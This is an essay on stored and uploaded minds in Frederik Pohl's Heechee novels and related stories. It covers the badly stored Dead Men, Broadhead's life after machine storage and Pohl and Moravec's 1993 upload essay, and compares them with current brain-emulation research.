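# Stored minds in Frederik Pohl's Heechee novels: the Dead Men and Robinette Broadhead's life after death

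## The Heechee novels and Pohl's earlier stories of stored minds

The American writer Frederik Pohl (1919–2013) published the five science fiction novels of the Heechee series between 1977 and 2004. The Heechee are an alien species who visited the solar system hundreds of thousands of years ago and then vanished, leaving behind working starships and machines that can keep a mind going after its body has died. The Dead Men are human prospectors who died aboard a huge Heechee vessel. Its machines stored their minds badly, and they ramble, sulk and repeat themselves. The hero, a man named Robinette Broadhead, dies in the third novel, is stored successfully, and narrates the fourth as a mind in a machine. The novels call this move into machine storage "vastening".

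Outside fiction, transferring or copying a person's mind into a computer is usually called mind uploading. It remains hypothetical, though the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* describes it as a staple of science fiction that has become a matter of serious academic debate. Pohl's novels are useful here because they put a botched transfer and a successful one in the same fictional world, and give the successfully transferred man several hundred pages to describe his condition and worry about it. They are not evidence that uploading would work. In *Souls in Silicon*, an essay for the magazine *Omni*, Pohl and the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) thought it a good bet that something of the kind would be real within a few computer generations, if it could be done at all.

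### The five novels

*Gateway* (1977) was first serialised in *Galaxy* magazine from November 1976. Gateway is an asteroid riddled with Heechee tunnels and holding nearly a thousand small Heechee ships. Humans can launch the ships but cannot read the controls, so every trip goes to an unknown place for an unknown length of time. A corporation lets volunteers risk flying them. Some come back rich, many come back dead, and others never return. Broadhead, a worker in the food mines on Earth, wins a lottery and buys a one-way ticket to the asteroid. According to the plot summary in *The Heechee Series by Frederik Pohl* (Wilcox, 2019), his first two trips bring him nothing, and on the third a black hole traps his ship and its companion. He escapes without Gelle-Klara Moynlin, the woman he loves, and the bonus for the scientific data makes him wealthy. In an introduction to a German edition of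 the first three novels, the science fiction writer Terry Bisson points out that much of the book is a dialogue between an older, guilt-ridden Broadhead and his artificial psychotherapist. The therapist is a computer program named Sigfrid von Shrink.

The Dead Men first appear in *Beyond the Blue Event Horizon* (1980). Wan, a fifteen-year-old boy who has been alone since he was four, travels back and forth between two Heechee artifacts. One is a factory that turns the chemical elements in comets into food. The other is Heechee Heaven, the vessel that holds the Dead Men and that humans later refit as a colony ship. The Dead Men are Wan's only friends, though he switches them off when they bore him. In the first chapter, which Macmillan offers as an excerpt, he puts on a headset and dials them by number. He gets a woman who drifts from astrophysics to her partner's affair, then a professor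 lecturing to no one on T. S. Eliot. Only the third, a joker called Tiny Jim, will hold a conversation.

The rest of the book gradually explains who the Dead Men are. They had flown to Heechee artifacts in ships that would not take them home, and when they died, the machines there saved their memories and personalities imperfectly. The Heechee also store their own dead, as "Ancient Ancestors" whom living Heechee carry about in pods. Wan has been sleeping on a Heechee couch that transmits his dreams to everyone on Earth, with disastrous results. Broadhead is in the background for most of this novel. He is rich and married to Essie, a brilliant programmer, but still longs for Klara. Albert Einstein, a program with the physicist's looks and manner, finds and explains scientific information for him.

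Pohl serialised *Heechee Rendezvous* (1984) in *Amazing* before it came out as a book. Wan, searching for his lost father, accidentally pulls Klara out of her black hole. Broadhead sets off after them but dies on the way, and his mind goes into machine storage. Living Heechee finally appear, and the novel explains that they disappeared into a black hole to hide from the Assassins, or the Foe, beings of pure energy that the Heechee believe have destroyed every organic intelligence they met.

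*The Annals of the Heechee* (1987) takes place about a century after *Gateway*. Humans and Heechee are now allies and keep watch for the Foe. The machine-stored Broadhead follows suspicious transmissions to an island in the Pacific, and his first contact with the Foe decides the fate of both species.

After that, Pohl did not return to the main story for many years. *The Gateway Trip* (1990) collects short pieces, including "The Merchants of Venus", the 1972 novella that began the series. *The Boy Who Would Live Forever* (2004), which he built partly from three stories from the previous five years, begins a new story with a teenager who leaves Istanbul for Gateway. Broadhead's death and his life afterwards appear mainly in *Heechee Rendezvous* and *The Annals of the Heechee*.

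### Uploading, emulation and preserved brains

Readers can easily confuse storage in the novels with two things that real laboratories work on. In fiction, "upload" has come to mean copying or transferring a personality into a sentient piece of software, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Upload*. This definition specifies the result but not the method. It also assumes that the software is sentient, which a philosopher would want to debate.

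Whole brain emulation is a research goal with a more exact definition. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes it as building a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail. The report distinguishes this from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Its example of simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make up something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A true emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

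The distinction matters for reading Pohl because his characters mostly judge a stored mind by how it talks. The stored Broadhead sounds like the living one, but under these definitions a good simulation would too, so nothing in his conversation could settle whether he was a simulation.

Preserving a brain is different from emulating one. Chemically fixing the dead tissue is an early step in mapping a brain's wiring. Researchers then cut the tissue into slices, often just tens of nanometres thick, photograph them under an electron microscope, and trace the nerve cells from slice to slice with software and a lot of human correction. A fixed brain keeps its structure, and perhaps someone could one day build an emulation from it, but on its own it computes nothing and isn't conscious.

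A complete wiring map is not enough to emulate a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues count several full maps of the adult fruit fly's brain, but working out what a circuit does from its structure alone is still an unsolved problem, and no method has recorded every spike of nearly every neuron across the whole brain of any animal. In September 2026, after the release of a map of the male fly's central nervous system, people posted videos of "virtual flies" playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could trace did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and he concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

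Early science fiction generally preserved a person's mind by keeping the brain itself. Pohl and Moravec give the example of Neil R. Jones's "The Jameson Satellite" (1931), in which a professor has his corpse shot into orbit. Forty million years later, passing aliens thaw out his brain and install it in a metal body. Pohl and Moravec objected that a living brain loses cells every day and will decay in any container, so a computer is the more promising place to keep a mind. The Heechee novels take the same view, and their Dead Men no longer have brains.

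### Stored minds before Heechee Heaven

Pohl had been thinking about stored minds for decades. In "The Tunnel Under the World", which *Galaxy* printed in January 1955, a man named Burckhardt notices that his town, Tylerton, keeps repeating the 15th of June. He finds out why in a chemical plant that runs on copied minds. In the text, available from Project Gutenberg, technicians strap down an expert chemist and probe his brain with electronic needles. A machine scans the patterns of his mind and turns them into charts and waves. The technicians then impress those waves on a computer, once or a thousand times.

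Burckhardt himself turns out to be such a copy, in a robot body. An explosion at the plant killed him and some 21,000 others on the 14th. An advertising man named Dorchin then had their patterns copied from their brains to test sales campaigns on a whole town. A robot who works for Dorchin explains that copying a dead brain is easier than copying a living one, since "the dead can't say no". Houses stand empty where the blast completely destroyed the occupants' brains. Every midnight, Dorchin's crews erase the day from the robots' memories.

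Much of the Heechee series is already present in this story. People are copied when they die, the state of the brain limits the copying, and a stored person is at the mercy of whoever runs the machine. Pohl also describes the process both as copying a mind and as moving it, and he never reconciles the two, though the later books take up the question. The chemist is plainly copied, since there can be a thousand of him. But the robot who explains all this to Burckhardt is a woman of nearly sixty whose own body lies asleep elsewhere, and she talks as if she had moved out of it and could move back.

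"The Schematic Man" describes a single copied mind from the inside. The narrator, a computer scientist with a rather sad life, uses his graduate students and all the computing power he can get to build a mathematical model of his own mind. By the end his memory has developed gaps. The blogger mporcius (2025), in *Frederik Pohl*, takes the ending to mean that the narrator cannot tell whether he is the human academic, gone mad in an institution, or the second-rate copy in the machine. He has only his memories to go on, and a copy would have the same memories with the same gaps.

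Pohl wrote the story for *Playboy*, which had shown him, Arthur C. Clarke and Thomas Disch a picture of an abstract bust with its parts labelled and asked each of them for a story to go with it. He sent in two, and the magazine rejected this one. A couple of years later he revised it slightly and resubmitted it, and *Playboy* published it in January 1969.

Pohl did not invent the idea of stored minds. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives examples going back to "Ghost" (1943), by Henry Kuttner and C. L. Moore, in which a suicidal man's despair imprints itself on a supercomputer. It also includes Cordwainer Smith's "Think Blue, Count Two" (1963), in which a computer made from a mouse's brain carries several human personalities. When a character in Smith's story asks whether the mouse brain is dead, the reply is "No," then "Yes," then "Who knows?"

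Stored minds became a common theme in the 1980s. Vernor Vinge's *True Names* came out in 1981 and Rudy Rucker's *Software*, whose hero passes as pure information into a computer that operates his new robot body, in 1982. *Heechee Rendezvous* followed in 1984 and Greg Bear's *Eon* in 1985. The encyclopedia groups *Heechee Rendezvous* and *Eon* with later novels such as Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), as books that imagine a software afterlife more or less open to everyone. It also raises doubt about whether copied information about the state of a brain really amounts to the person, which applies to all of these books.

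### Reception

*Gateway* won the Hugo, the Nebula and the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, three of the field's main prizes. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Pohl, Frederik* calls it almost certainly his best novel. More than 840,000 paperback copies were in print by the spring of 1988, according to the Locus index.

Critics disagreed about the sequels, most sharply about *The Annals of the Heechee*. Kirkus Reviews (1987) thought the series had become steadily less involving and called this volume "the dullest of the lot", with no plot, boring characters and too many passages of cosmology. The criticism matters here because *Annals* spends more time with stored minds than any of the other novels. The complaint about plot is partly justified, since the narrator lives at machine speed and talks through the long waits while ordinary people finish a sentence.

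Other reviewers were less bothered. Publishers Weekly (1987) found the aliens cute and thought the computer programs made too many wisecracks, but enjoyed the "restless, loquacious narrator" and the pace at which he solved problems and found new ones. Locus highly recommended the book and credited Pohl with bringing a galaxy-wide saga to a satisfactory close, which E. E. "Doc" Smith, the pioneer of such stories, had never managed. David Langford, writing in the British games magazine *White Dwarf* in February 1988, rated the prose no better than a "good average" but still considered the novel a classy piece of old-fashioned hard science fiction, the kind that tries to respect real physics.

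## How a mind is stored, and why the Dead Men went wrong

Pohl explains the storing of minds in much less detail than black holes, whose radius formula Albert Einstein chalks on a blackboard in *Beyond the Blue Event Horizon* (Pohl, 1980). Readers must piece the process together from remarks scattered over several novels. The Heechee devise the technique, a stored australopithecine tries it on human castaways, and Broadhead's wife adapts it in time to save her husband.

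### The Ancient Ancestors

The Ancient Ancestors, the stored minds of dead Heechee, travel in a pod that hangs between the legs of a living Heechee. Heechee seats are shaped to leave room for this pod. In the earlier book, Albert reports that a Heechee seat fits neither human beings nor the Old Ones, the bearded, frog-jawed people who live on Heechee Heaven, and he admits that he doesn't know whom it was for.

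The Ancestors can still talk and remember, and their bearers consult them for knowledge and advice. They have lost their bodies and can no longer go anywhere by themselves, but they are still sane. According to Wilcox, the same process preserved the human prospectors, but imperfectly. Most of the evidence for why the results differed comes from the mind in charge of Heechee Heaven.

### The Oldest One

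More than half a million years ago, Heechee visitors to Earth captured some australopithecines, early relatives of human beings, and left them to breed on Heechee Heaven, hoping they would become intelligent. Their descendants are the Old Ones. Pohl writes that they took a hundred thousand years to grasp the idea of writing, and nearly half a million more to produce one individual wise enough for real work. This was the Oldest One, whose mind has run in a machine ever since and whom the others treat as a god.

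He remembers the end of his first life, when he lay helpless while needles put him to sleep and whirling knives were ready to open his skull. Then he woke "as his exact self", with all his knowledge and skills, in a great metal body with crystals for ears, lenses for eyes and long, soft feelers.

Even this good transfer has aged badly. A stored mind of his kind lasts perhaps several thousand years, and he has stretched that to a quarter of a million by spending most of his time on standby, when he does not dream. For him, a sleep of under ten years is short. He can recall anything from either of his lives if he remembers where he put it, but sometimes he can't, because there is too much to search. His judgment has also been slipping for thousands of years, as he knows, so he is an unreliable witness about the Dead Men.

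### From castaways to Dead Men

Nearly twenty people reached Heechee Heaven by chance, in nine ships. The ships' course controls shut down on arrival, as the Heechee had designed them to, so the passengers could not leave. At first the Oldest One was terrified that they were his Heechee masters, come to reproach him. Once he realized they were not, he had the Old Ones kill the first few immediately and store their minds, because he found minds easier to deal with in machine form. He let others live on in disused parts of the vessel, where some caught diseases from the Old Ones and died. He had some of these later arrivals stored too, after they died.

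The Old Ones do the surgery themselves under the machines' direction, and each generation teaches the next. When new captives arrive, the Oldest One asks whether anyone still knows how to prepare an intruder for storage, and the leader replies that he prepared the last two. If the skill had died out, the Oldest One would have made some of his people practise brain surgery on others.

The resulting minds are stored in small spheres at the edge of the vessel, each with equipment for reading it out. Wan reaches them by dialing numbers, including fourteen, fifty-seven and a three-digit number, although fewer than twenty humans ever landed. Albert's analysis suggests the numbers run so high because some of the stored minds are not human. These minds use language poorly and probably belong to Old Ones. The Oldest One stores one or two of his people every dozen generations as interpreters, because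 the language of the living keeps drifting away from his.

### Wan's guardians

The Dead Men are bad company, but they look after Wan in their way. He learned German, Russian, Cantonese and Finnish from them, in addition to his parents' Spanish and English. Once or twice a year, when they remember, they catch him with a small mobile machine and give him a medical examination. They have filled his teeth, given him vitamin injections and once fitted him with glasses, which he refuses to wear. They remind him to study. They also urge him to steal books from the golden corridors, where the Old Ones may catch him, and cannot explain clearly what would happen if he were caught.

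The Dead Men can run equipment, teach a language and carry out a plan, but their abilities come and go. Each keeps returning to a favourite subject, and may stop making sense even on that. Henrietta, the astrophysicist whose husband had an affair on their last mission, usually does not notice that Wan is speaking to her. When she does, she asks who he is, gives the catalogue number of a galaxy, and goes back to talking about her husband.

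Tiny Jim, the joker, is the most coherent, and his faults are subtler. When challenged about one of his stories, he admits he made it up, so he can still tell an invention from a memory. But when Wan asks him why a violent act is wrong, he answers with a string of exact-looking fractions, works out the odds that Wan would enjoy it, and mentions the law as an afterthought. Pohl plays this for comedy, but it also shows how much a mind can lack and still talk fluently.

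One of the voices may belong to Wan's mother. The narrator of *Heechee Rendezvous* (1984) takes this for granted in the chapter available online as Baen's *Aboard the S. Ya*. But in the opening chapter of the 1980 novel, none of the voices claims Wan as a son, and he likes Henrietta partly because she sounds a little like the mother he remembers. Pohl was also inconsistent about Wan's father. In the 1980 novel, Wan remembers him on Heechee Heaven, shaking with fear after the Old Ones had caught him, but in the 1984 chapter he disappeared on another mission and Wan's mother was stranded without him.

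### What went wrong

The Oldest One complains that the stored human minds have a poor sense of time, answer questions erratically and have lost large parts of their memories. Some cannot be read at all. He is certain that the technique is sound, because it worked on him and on the Old Ones he stored, so he blames the humans and decides that there is "something wrong with their chemistry".

The machines were built for Heechee, and nobody had tried the process on a modern human before, but this may not explain why the Dead Men went wrong. The Old Ones aren't Heechee either, and by the Oldest One's account they were stored perfectly. They are australopithecines, close relatives of the prospectors. Albert finds that their chemistry is not quite human but too nearly human to have evolved around another star. If a technique designed for an alien species worked on australopithecines without loss,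 the chemical difference between them and humans is a weak explanation for its failure on the prospectors.

Other Heechee equipment also works well on human brains. The couch on which Wan sleeps picks up his dreams and, according to Baen's chapter, puts them into ten billion human heads, with no surgery at either end. Whatever is peculiar about human brains does not stop a Heechee machine from reading them in some way.

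Pohl's details allow less flattering explanations. The surgeons were Old Ones who rarely performed the operation and had learned it by word of mouth. Their supervisor admitted he was making mistakes. Some of the prospectors may have been sick or already dead when the work began, but that would not explain the poor results with the people the supervisor had killed for the purpose. Pohl does not choose between these possibilities, and the only diagnosis he offers comes from the supervisor, who had the most reason to blame the patients.

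Some of the damage is reversible. The Dead Men have a radio link to the comet-eating Food Factory and come into contact with computers on Earth through it. When the Oldest One next opens their minds, he is shocked to find that they have new memories and are more lucid, as if something had been trying to reprogram them. They cannot keep him out, and Pohl compares them to a frog on a dissecting table.

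Later, Essie writes a program that imitates Henrietta's husband, and Henrietta tells it a good deal about how Heechee technology works. She had known this all along but needed the right person to ask. Much of the Dead Men's apparent memory loss may therefore be a failure of retrieval, which better software or a more familiar voice could partly fix, though neither could restore the sections that were never recorded.

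### Broadhead's transfer

By the time of *Heechee Rendezvous*, roughly three decades after *Gateway*, Broadhead's health is failing. Transplants could keep him alive, but he still feels guilty about leaving Klara in the black hole and doesn't think he deserves them. He dies during the pursuit of Klara and Wan, and Essie has his mind moved into a machine. She is well placed to do this because her venture, Here After, adapts the Heechee method of storing the dead to work for humans.

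Kirkus Reviews (1984) describes the result as a "pseudoliving state" in a "datafan", from which Broadhead can reach any stored data. Humans had for decades called datafans prayer fans and bought them as curiosities. In the 1980 novel, they turn out to be the Heechee's books. Albert explains that they store information as holograms, which can be read only with a few microwatts of the right kind of microwave radiation, the same radiation that fills the Food Factory.

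Capacity was not the difficulty in storing a mind. Years before Broadhead's death, Essie's programs used circuits borrowed from Heechee technology and a shared memory of sixty billion gigabits, or 6 × 10¹⁹ bits. In their essay, Pohl and Moravec put the number of connections in a human brain at about 100 trillion, or 10¹⁴. That works out to 600,000 bits for each connection, although tens of thousands of other programs shared the memory.

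Broadhead, the narrator of the series, comes out of the process with his memory, guilt and talkativeness apparently intact. He no longer has a body, but he has access to a very large library. The publisher's description of the next novel, as reproduced on Goodreads, calls him "virtually immortal". He can now describe events he never saw, such as the pilot Audee Walthers brooding over his runaway wife aboard a ship 1,908 light-years from Earth. Kirkus Reviews attributes this omniscience to his access to stored data. That would explain how he knows what is in the ship's logs, but not how he knows about a pilot's private jealousy, so he must have heard about it from Walthers later or be filling it in.

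Pohl never explains how the brain is read. When the Oldest One is stored, Pohl describes needles, knives and an opened skull, and afterwards the mind is in a machine. He does not say whether the instruments trace the connections between nerve cells, record their electrical activity or analyse their chemistry, or how soon after death the work must start. A reader therefore cannot tell what the process failed to measure in the Dead Men, or what Essie changed to make it succeed with her husband. Pohl returned to the problem in 1993 with the help of a roboticist.

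### The comb in "Souls in Silicon"

The patient in the essay by Pohl and Moravec is nearly 90 and has six months to live because of an incurable abdominal disease. His brain is still healthy, so the surgeons have time to work on a living mind, which the surgeons of Heechee Heaven lacked. Hospital staff test his memory, reflexes and IQ. Then two brain surgeons, an anaesthetist, four nurses and five computer experts gather around him. He stays awake, since the brain feels no pain, and can watch on a monitor if he wants to.

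The surgeons remove a piece of skull and expose the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that carries signals between the two halves of the brain. The computer experts use tiny manipulators to slide a fine comb into it. The tines slip between the fibres without cutting them until every fibre touches at least one electrical contact. This takes about eight hours.

At first, the computer attached to the comb only relays and monitors the traffic between the two hemispheres. The patient wears it as a helmet. It gradually builds a model of his brain activity while also serving as extra memory. When the model is nearly complete, the computer begins to insert its own signals, strong enough to override the normal traffic if necessary. As the brain deteriorates, the computer takes over its functions one by one, so the mind is already running in the machine when the brain dies. There is no single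 moment of transfer, and whether the result is the same person is a separate question.

The comb has 100,000 tines with 100,000 contacts each, which makes 10 billion contacts. The essay gives the corpus callosum half a billion fibres, so each fibre gets 20 contacts on average. Contacts on the same fibre mostly pick up the same signal, so the extra ones guard against bad connections but give the computer little more information about the brain. The computer therefore has to work out 100 trillion connections from half a billion separate signals, or 200,000 connections for every fibre.

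On a simple count, a few months of recording would provide enough data. If the patient lives for five months after the operation, about 13 million seconds, and each fibre yields just one useful bit per second, the computer would collect some 6.5 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 65 for every connection in the brain.

The harder problem is that the corpus callosum is the wrong place to record a mind. Most connections link cells within one hemisphere, and their activity affects the traffic through the corpus callosum only indirectly, mixed with the activity of countless others. Many different arrangements of connections could produce the same traffic. Surgeons have cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy, and the patients kept their memories and personalities, so much of a person's mind evidently does not depend on what passes through it.

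Memories that the patient doesn't think of during those months may leave no recognisable trace in the traffic. According to the essay, the computer will learn everything he knows about his life, back to his third birthday party. But if the party left no trace, the finished model would have to guess what happened, and a good model would guess convincingly. Unlike the Dead Men, whose gaps are obvious, a mind copied through the comb might have gaps that neither it nor its family could detect.

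The comb can send signals as well as receive them, so the computer could improve its chances by sending small test signals into the brain and observing the response. This would distinguish some of the arrangements that look alike if it only listens. In the essay, however, the computer mainly uses this ability to take over, after the model is almost finished.

Pohl and Moravec admitted some of the limits themselves. The corpus callosum does not directly reach important regions such as the brainstem and the cerebellum, so the operation might need more connections than their single comb provides. Nerves are also hard to join to wires because nerve signals are partly chemical, and they conceded that no one could say what form a suitable interface would take. Computing power was another obstacle. They estimated that a typical computer in 1993 had about the brainpower of a housefly, but expected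 that to change early in the 21st century. They compared the state of mind transfer to that of computing in 1945 or nuclear energy in 1938, and set their imaginary operation 20 to 50 years ahead, between 2013 and 2043.

Researchers working on whole brain emulation use a more laborious method than the comb. They want a map of the wiring from preserved tissue and recordings of neural activity in living animals, and in 2026 they do not have enough of either for a human brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and its wiring diagram dates from 1986. The adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons in its brain, and no one has yet turned a map of it into a working emulation, for the reasons that Zanichelli and colleagues and Mineault give. The essay's 100 billion neurons are about 700,000 times as many as the fly has, and almost half of the essay's 30-year window has passed.

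## What life in storage is like

Pohl described life after the transfer twice, in *The Annals of the Heechee* (Pohl, 1987) and in the 1993 essay, and the two accounts agree on most things. Stored people can see, hear and taste. They live wherever they like, look up whatever they want to know and think much faster than before. The novel is gloomier. Broadhead says near the start that he fills his vast amounts of time with study, play, plans and work, and that he grieves all the while.

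### The party on Wrinkle Rock

The book opens with a party for the hundredth anniversary of Gateway's discovery. The asteroid is now a retirement home, nicknamed Wrinkle Rock, where gravity is so weak that frail people can turn somersaults. When a resident's body is past repair, the staff move the mind into a machine. Albert counts 3,726 former prospectors at the party, nearly half of them machine-stored.

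Broadhead arrives at the asteroid with a copy of his wife, which he calls his portable Essie. The living Essie wrote the copy and updates it from time to time. The two stored Broadheads leave their data aboard their ship and move about through the asteroid's electrical circuits. The paperback blurb of *Annals of the Heechee* (Pohl, 1988) describes him as "flitting along the wires from party to party", which fits the first chapter.

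The prospectors' old casino, the Blue Hell, is now a sunroom for the weakest residents, so the stored guests drink in a simulated one. It has waitresses, a three-piece band playing hits from a century ago, iced vodka and smoked herring. The vodka makes them drunk but leaves no hangover. If Broadhead wants fried chicken in front of the Taj Mahal, the system fetches the files for both and he is there. Stored people can also choose how they look. Sheri Loffat, who died the year before as a great-grandmother, appears as young as she was when she and Broadhead were lovers on Gateway, wearing the same clothes.

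Stored people can also perceive the real world, but only through the equipment connected to them. When Broadhead visits the cramped room where he once lived, he turns on sensors he rarely uses so that he can smell it. The Heechee's Ancient Ancestors cannot see or hear, but the cleverest have learned to read signals from cameras and instruments almost as well as if they could.

Pohl and Moravec made the same point about the living brain, which is itself blind and deaf and gets all its information from the sense organs. They concluded that cameras and microphones would do just as well, and that a stored person might also sense infrared, ultraviolet or radio. Their one worry came from Jerome Lettvin of MIT, who had described people blind from birth who gained their sight as adults, found it disorienting and in many cases killed themselves. Pohl and Moravec suggested in their essay that a few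 extra programs might prevent this in a machine, but they didn't explain what the programs would do.

Broadhead still has the feelings he had when he was alive in a body, including sexual jealousy. Albert, who narrates one chapter, explains this jealousy as a way for animals to make sure that the young they raise are their own. Broadhead understands the theory but is still jealous, even though he has no body and never fathered a child.

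Broadhead's knowledge is also limited in a human way, because he doesn't always listen. He has learned Russian and several other languages, and Albert can find him almost any fact. But for several chapters he doesn't know that Klara is at the party, along with Dane Metchnikov, another prospector he left behind at the black hole. Albert keeps trying to tell him about guests he might care about, and Broadhead keeps cutting him off.

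Because stored people can conjure up their own surroundings, they have rules of etiquette. Polite ones make contact discreetly before they appear, as if knocking at a door, and do not force their scenery on others. General Julio Cassata, who helps run the watch on the Foe, ignores these rules and appears in front of Broadhead in the middle of the greetings, with his desk, medals and cigar.

### Seconds and hours

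According to the essay, a stored person can "do in seconds what takes your meat friends hours to accomplish", and comes to find living colleagues "a little slow and dull". If, for illustration, each real second felt like an hour, a ten-minute talk with a living person would feel like 600 hours, or 25 days, to the stored person.

Broadhead's own figure is much larger. He says that Albert has been with him for fifty years, or fifty million, and uses the same ratio of a million to one elsewhere. At that rate, the ten-minute talk lasts 19 years. Here are both rates applied to that talk and to some events at the party:

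| Event and clock time | If a second feels like an hour | At a million to one |
|---|---|---|
| Broadhead's ship docks: a quarter of a second | 15 minutes | 3 days |
| Klara says how glad she is to see him: 1.5 seconds or more | 1.5 hours | 17 days |
| A conversation: 10 minutes | 25 days | 19 years |
| Cassata forbids ships to leave: 30 minutes | 75 days | 57 years |
| Cassata's copy has until its report: 5 hours or more | 2 years | 570 years |

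The scenes fit the lower rate better, so the figure of a million is probably an exaggeration. While the ship docks, Broadhead and Essie make love, laze about, take a shower and look over the other ships. That is a lot for 15 minutes, but it would hardly fill three days.

Even the lower rate makes ordinary friendship very difficult. When Broadhead finally learns Klara is there, he wants to appear in front of her at once. Essie tells him to behave like a decent human being, show himself at the edge of the trees and walk up slowly, so Klara can prepare herself. He complains that this will take forever, and she points out that he has forever. So he sets an image of himself walking and goes off to quarrel with Cassata. Klara has begun to greet the image by the time the quarrel ends. Before she finishes her sentence, he and Essie have moved to a simulation of their old porch, had a drink and talked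 over his feelings about both women.

Broadhead compares the way he talks with living friends to the way chess masters he watched in parks as a boy played many games at once. A master playing twenty games looks at each board when he reaches it, makes his move and walks on, so he doesn't have to keep twenty positions in his head. Broadhead likewise leaves an image smiling at each friend, lets his subroutines run it, and comes back when there is something to decide. He gives the friend his full attention for a tiny part of the conversation, and the friend can't tell which part.

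Broadhead compares his difficulty in talking to the living with the Heechee's difficulty in talking to the Sluggards. The Heechee long ago discovered these intelligent creatures, who drift in the dense, freezing gas of their planet and think so slowly that one question and its answer might take six months. A Heechee listening post records a political debate that has lasted 61 years, which the Sluggards experience as seven hours, a ratio of about 76,000 to one. The noise of the Heechee ship killed Sluggards, and Broadhead adds that at least nobody usually dies when he talks to the living.

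Broadhead doesn't try slowing himself down at the party. A program can run slowly as well as fast, and the Oldest One survived for ages by spending most of them on standby. A stored man could slow down to keep his living wife company, though he would then fall behind his stored friends. This control matters more in the essay than in the novel, because the essay's hero ends up training for a NASA mission to Pluto, for which he is ideal because he needs no air or food. The New Horizons probe took nine and a half years to get there. If each second felt like an hour, the trip would feel like 34,000 years.

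Broadhead's feelings, as well as his speed, keep him from the living. He never sees the living Essie, although she is still his wife, because he couldn't bear it. He assumes that she takes a lover now and then, which he thinks is fair, but he does not want to know about it.

### General Cassata's copy

The living can overcome the difference in speed by sending a doppel, a copy that enters the machine, holds the whole conversation at machine speed and then tells its original what happened. Even when the other person is on a distant planet, the exchange may take only seconds. The Cassata who interrupts the party is a doppel, while the living general is on a satellite hundreds of thousands of kilometres away.

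Cassata confers like this almost every day, and if he kept his doppels there would soon be hundreds or thousands of him. There is plenty of room for them, but he considers a copy that knows everything he knows a security risk, since an enemy might find it and question it. Broadhead thinks this is ridiculous, and wonders how anyone would torture a thing without feet to burn. Cassata still erases his doppels, and each time he feels as if he were murdering a twin.

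The doppel at the party knows what is coming. He blusters, threatens to have Broadhead arrested and orders him to stop meddling in military matters. In response, Broadhead has Albert draft an order that would end all cooperation between his research institute and the military. The doppel gives in and mutters that "he" will be furious, meaning the living Cassata. Broadhead asks whether the doppel is becoming schizophrenic, but Essie thinks he is frightened because he has so little time left to live. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Avatars* mentions a copy in this novel who struggles to accept that he may be erased. The entry doesn't name him, but the description fits Cassata's doppel.

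Cassata could defend himself by pointing to how much survives. The living general keeps every memory he had when he made the copy, along with his rank, plans and friends. Nobody outside will miss the doppel, and the useful results of its errand are in the report. He could add that people lose whole evenings to drink or anaesthetics without thinking that anyone has died.

Erasing the doppel destroys any experience since the copying that he leaves out of his report. The living man only hears the report, so he doesn't acquire the doppel's memories. He will never remember the party, the young woman the doppel has been seeing there, or the fear. The doppel mentions that he doesn't have to report for another five or six hours. He experiences an hour for every second that passes, so he would lose two years or more. He also wants to go on living, and comparing erasure to a lost evening doesn't address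 that.

Cassata's doppel did agree to this in a way, since he remembers deciding to make a copy and knowing that he would erase it. But he presumably expected to be the one who stayed on the satellite. The encyclopedia describes two later stories that avoid this problem. In Greg Egan's "The Planck Dive" (1998), copies volunteer for a one-way trip into a black hole, knowing that their other selves will continue. In David Brin's *Kiln People* (2002), temporary copies can sometimes merge their memories back into the original. More simply, Cassata could switch his doppels off without deleting them, since storage space is not a problem.

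### Who keeps the machines running

Pohl and Moravec promise their patient eternity "as long as you go on paying your utility bills". He can pay them because he can still work. The compulsory retirement rule no longer applies to stored people, and his company wants to keep him, but he chooses to work for NASA instead. Pohl and Moravec don't explain what happens to a stored person whose skills nobody wants.

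Even Broadhead, reputedly the richest man in the universe, does not own his money. The law on dead people's property is unsettled, so the living Essie holds the fortune for him. She lets him spend a few hundred million whenever he likes.

Essie could also change Broadhead's mind directly, since she wrote his program. During their talk on the simulated porch, the portable Essie asks whether he is suggesting that she find and repair the faults that make him miserable. He says no at once, and she agrees. They settled long ago that she would leave his program as it was, faults included, so talking is the only treatment left. When asked for the first word that comes to mind, he says "mortality". She points out that he can hardly die when he is already dead, but this doesn't cheer him up.

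The Heechee revere their stored dead and also use them as equipment. A Heechee who needs the orbits of some planets gives the problem to a group of dead ancestors, as a human astronomer would give it to a computer. When the first expedition left the Sluggards, the crew picked their least valuable Ancestor, told her what to ask and how to reply, and left her alone in orbit for decades to wait for the answers. Pohl doesn't mention anyone asking whether she was willing to stay. The next ship found that she had stopped working, which the visitors regretted, but they had the data they wanted.

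In *The Boy Who Would Live Forever*, a stored mind can even be bought. When the Reverend Orbis McClune, a preacher who hates the Heechee, dies, Wan buys his stored mind. Wan has grown into a rich madman who wants to kill every Heechee, and McClune is torn between helping him and trying to stop him. Agreeing to be stored is very different from agreeing to belong to whoever pays. A buyer who controls the machine can presumably also copy the mind, alter it or turn it off.

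A Slashdot reviewer who signs himself Motor notes that *The Boy Who Would Live Forever* takes up some of the religious implications of storage. These are hard to avoid because McClune is a preacher. A believer who expects God's judgement after death could conclude that storage postpones it, and might object to the delay. Alternatively, a stored preacher could believe that his soul has already gone to be judged, which would make him an imitation left in the machine.

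### Why the Foe can wait

The Foe live inside a kugelblitz, a black hole made of energy. They have added mass to the universe so that it will eventually stop expanding and collapse, apparently in the hope that the next universe will suit them better. Albert admires this as an elegant long-term project, but he has never persuaded Broadhead to see it that way.

Humans and Heechee watch the kugelblitz from a huge wheel-shaped station. After an alarm, the authorities send the station's children to Earth, and Publishers Weekly says these refugees unknowingly bring the Foe with them. According to Kirkus Reviews, the Foe hide in the pods that hold Ancient Ancestors. The Foe frighten Broadhead badly and then talk with Albert, and both humans and Heechee survive.

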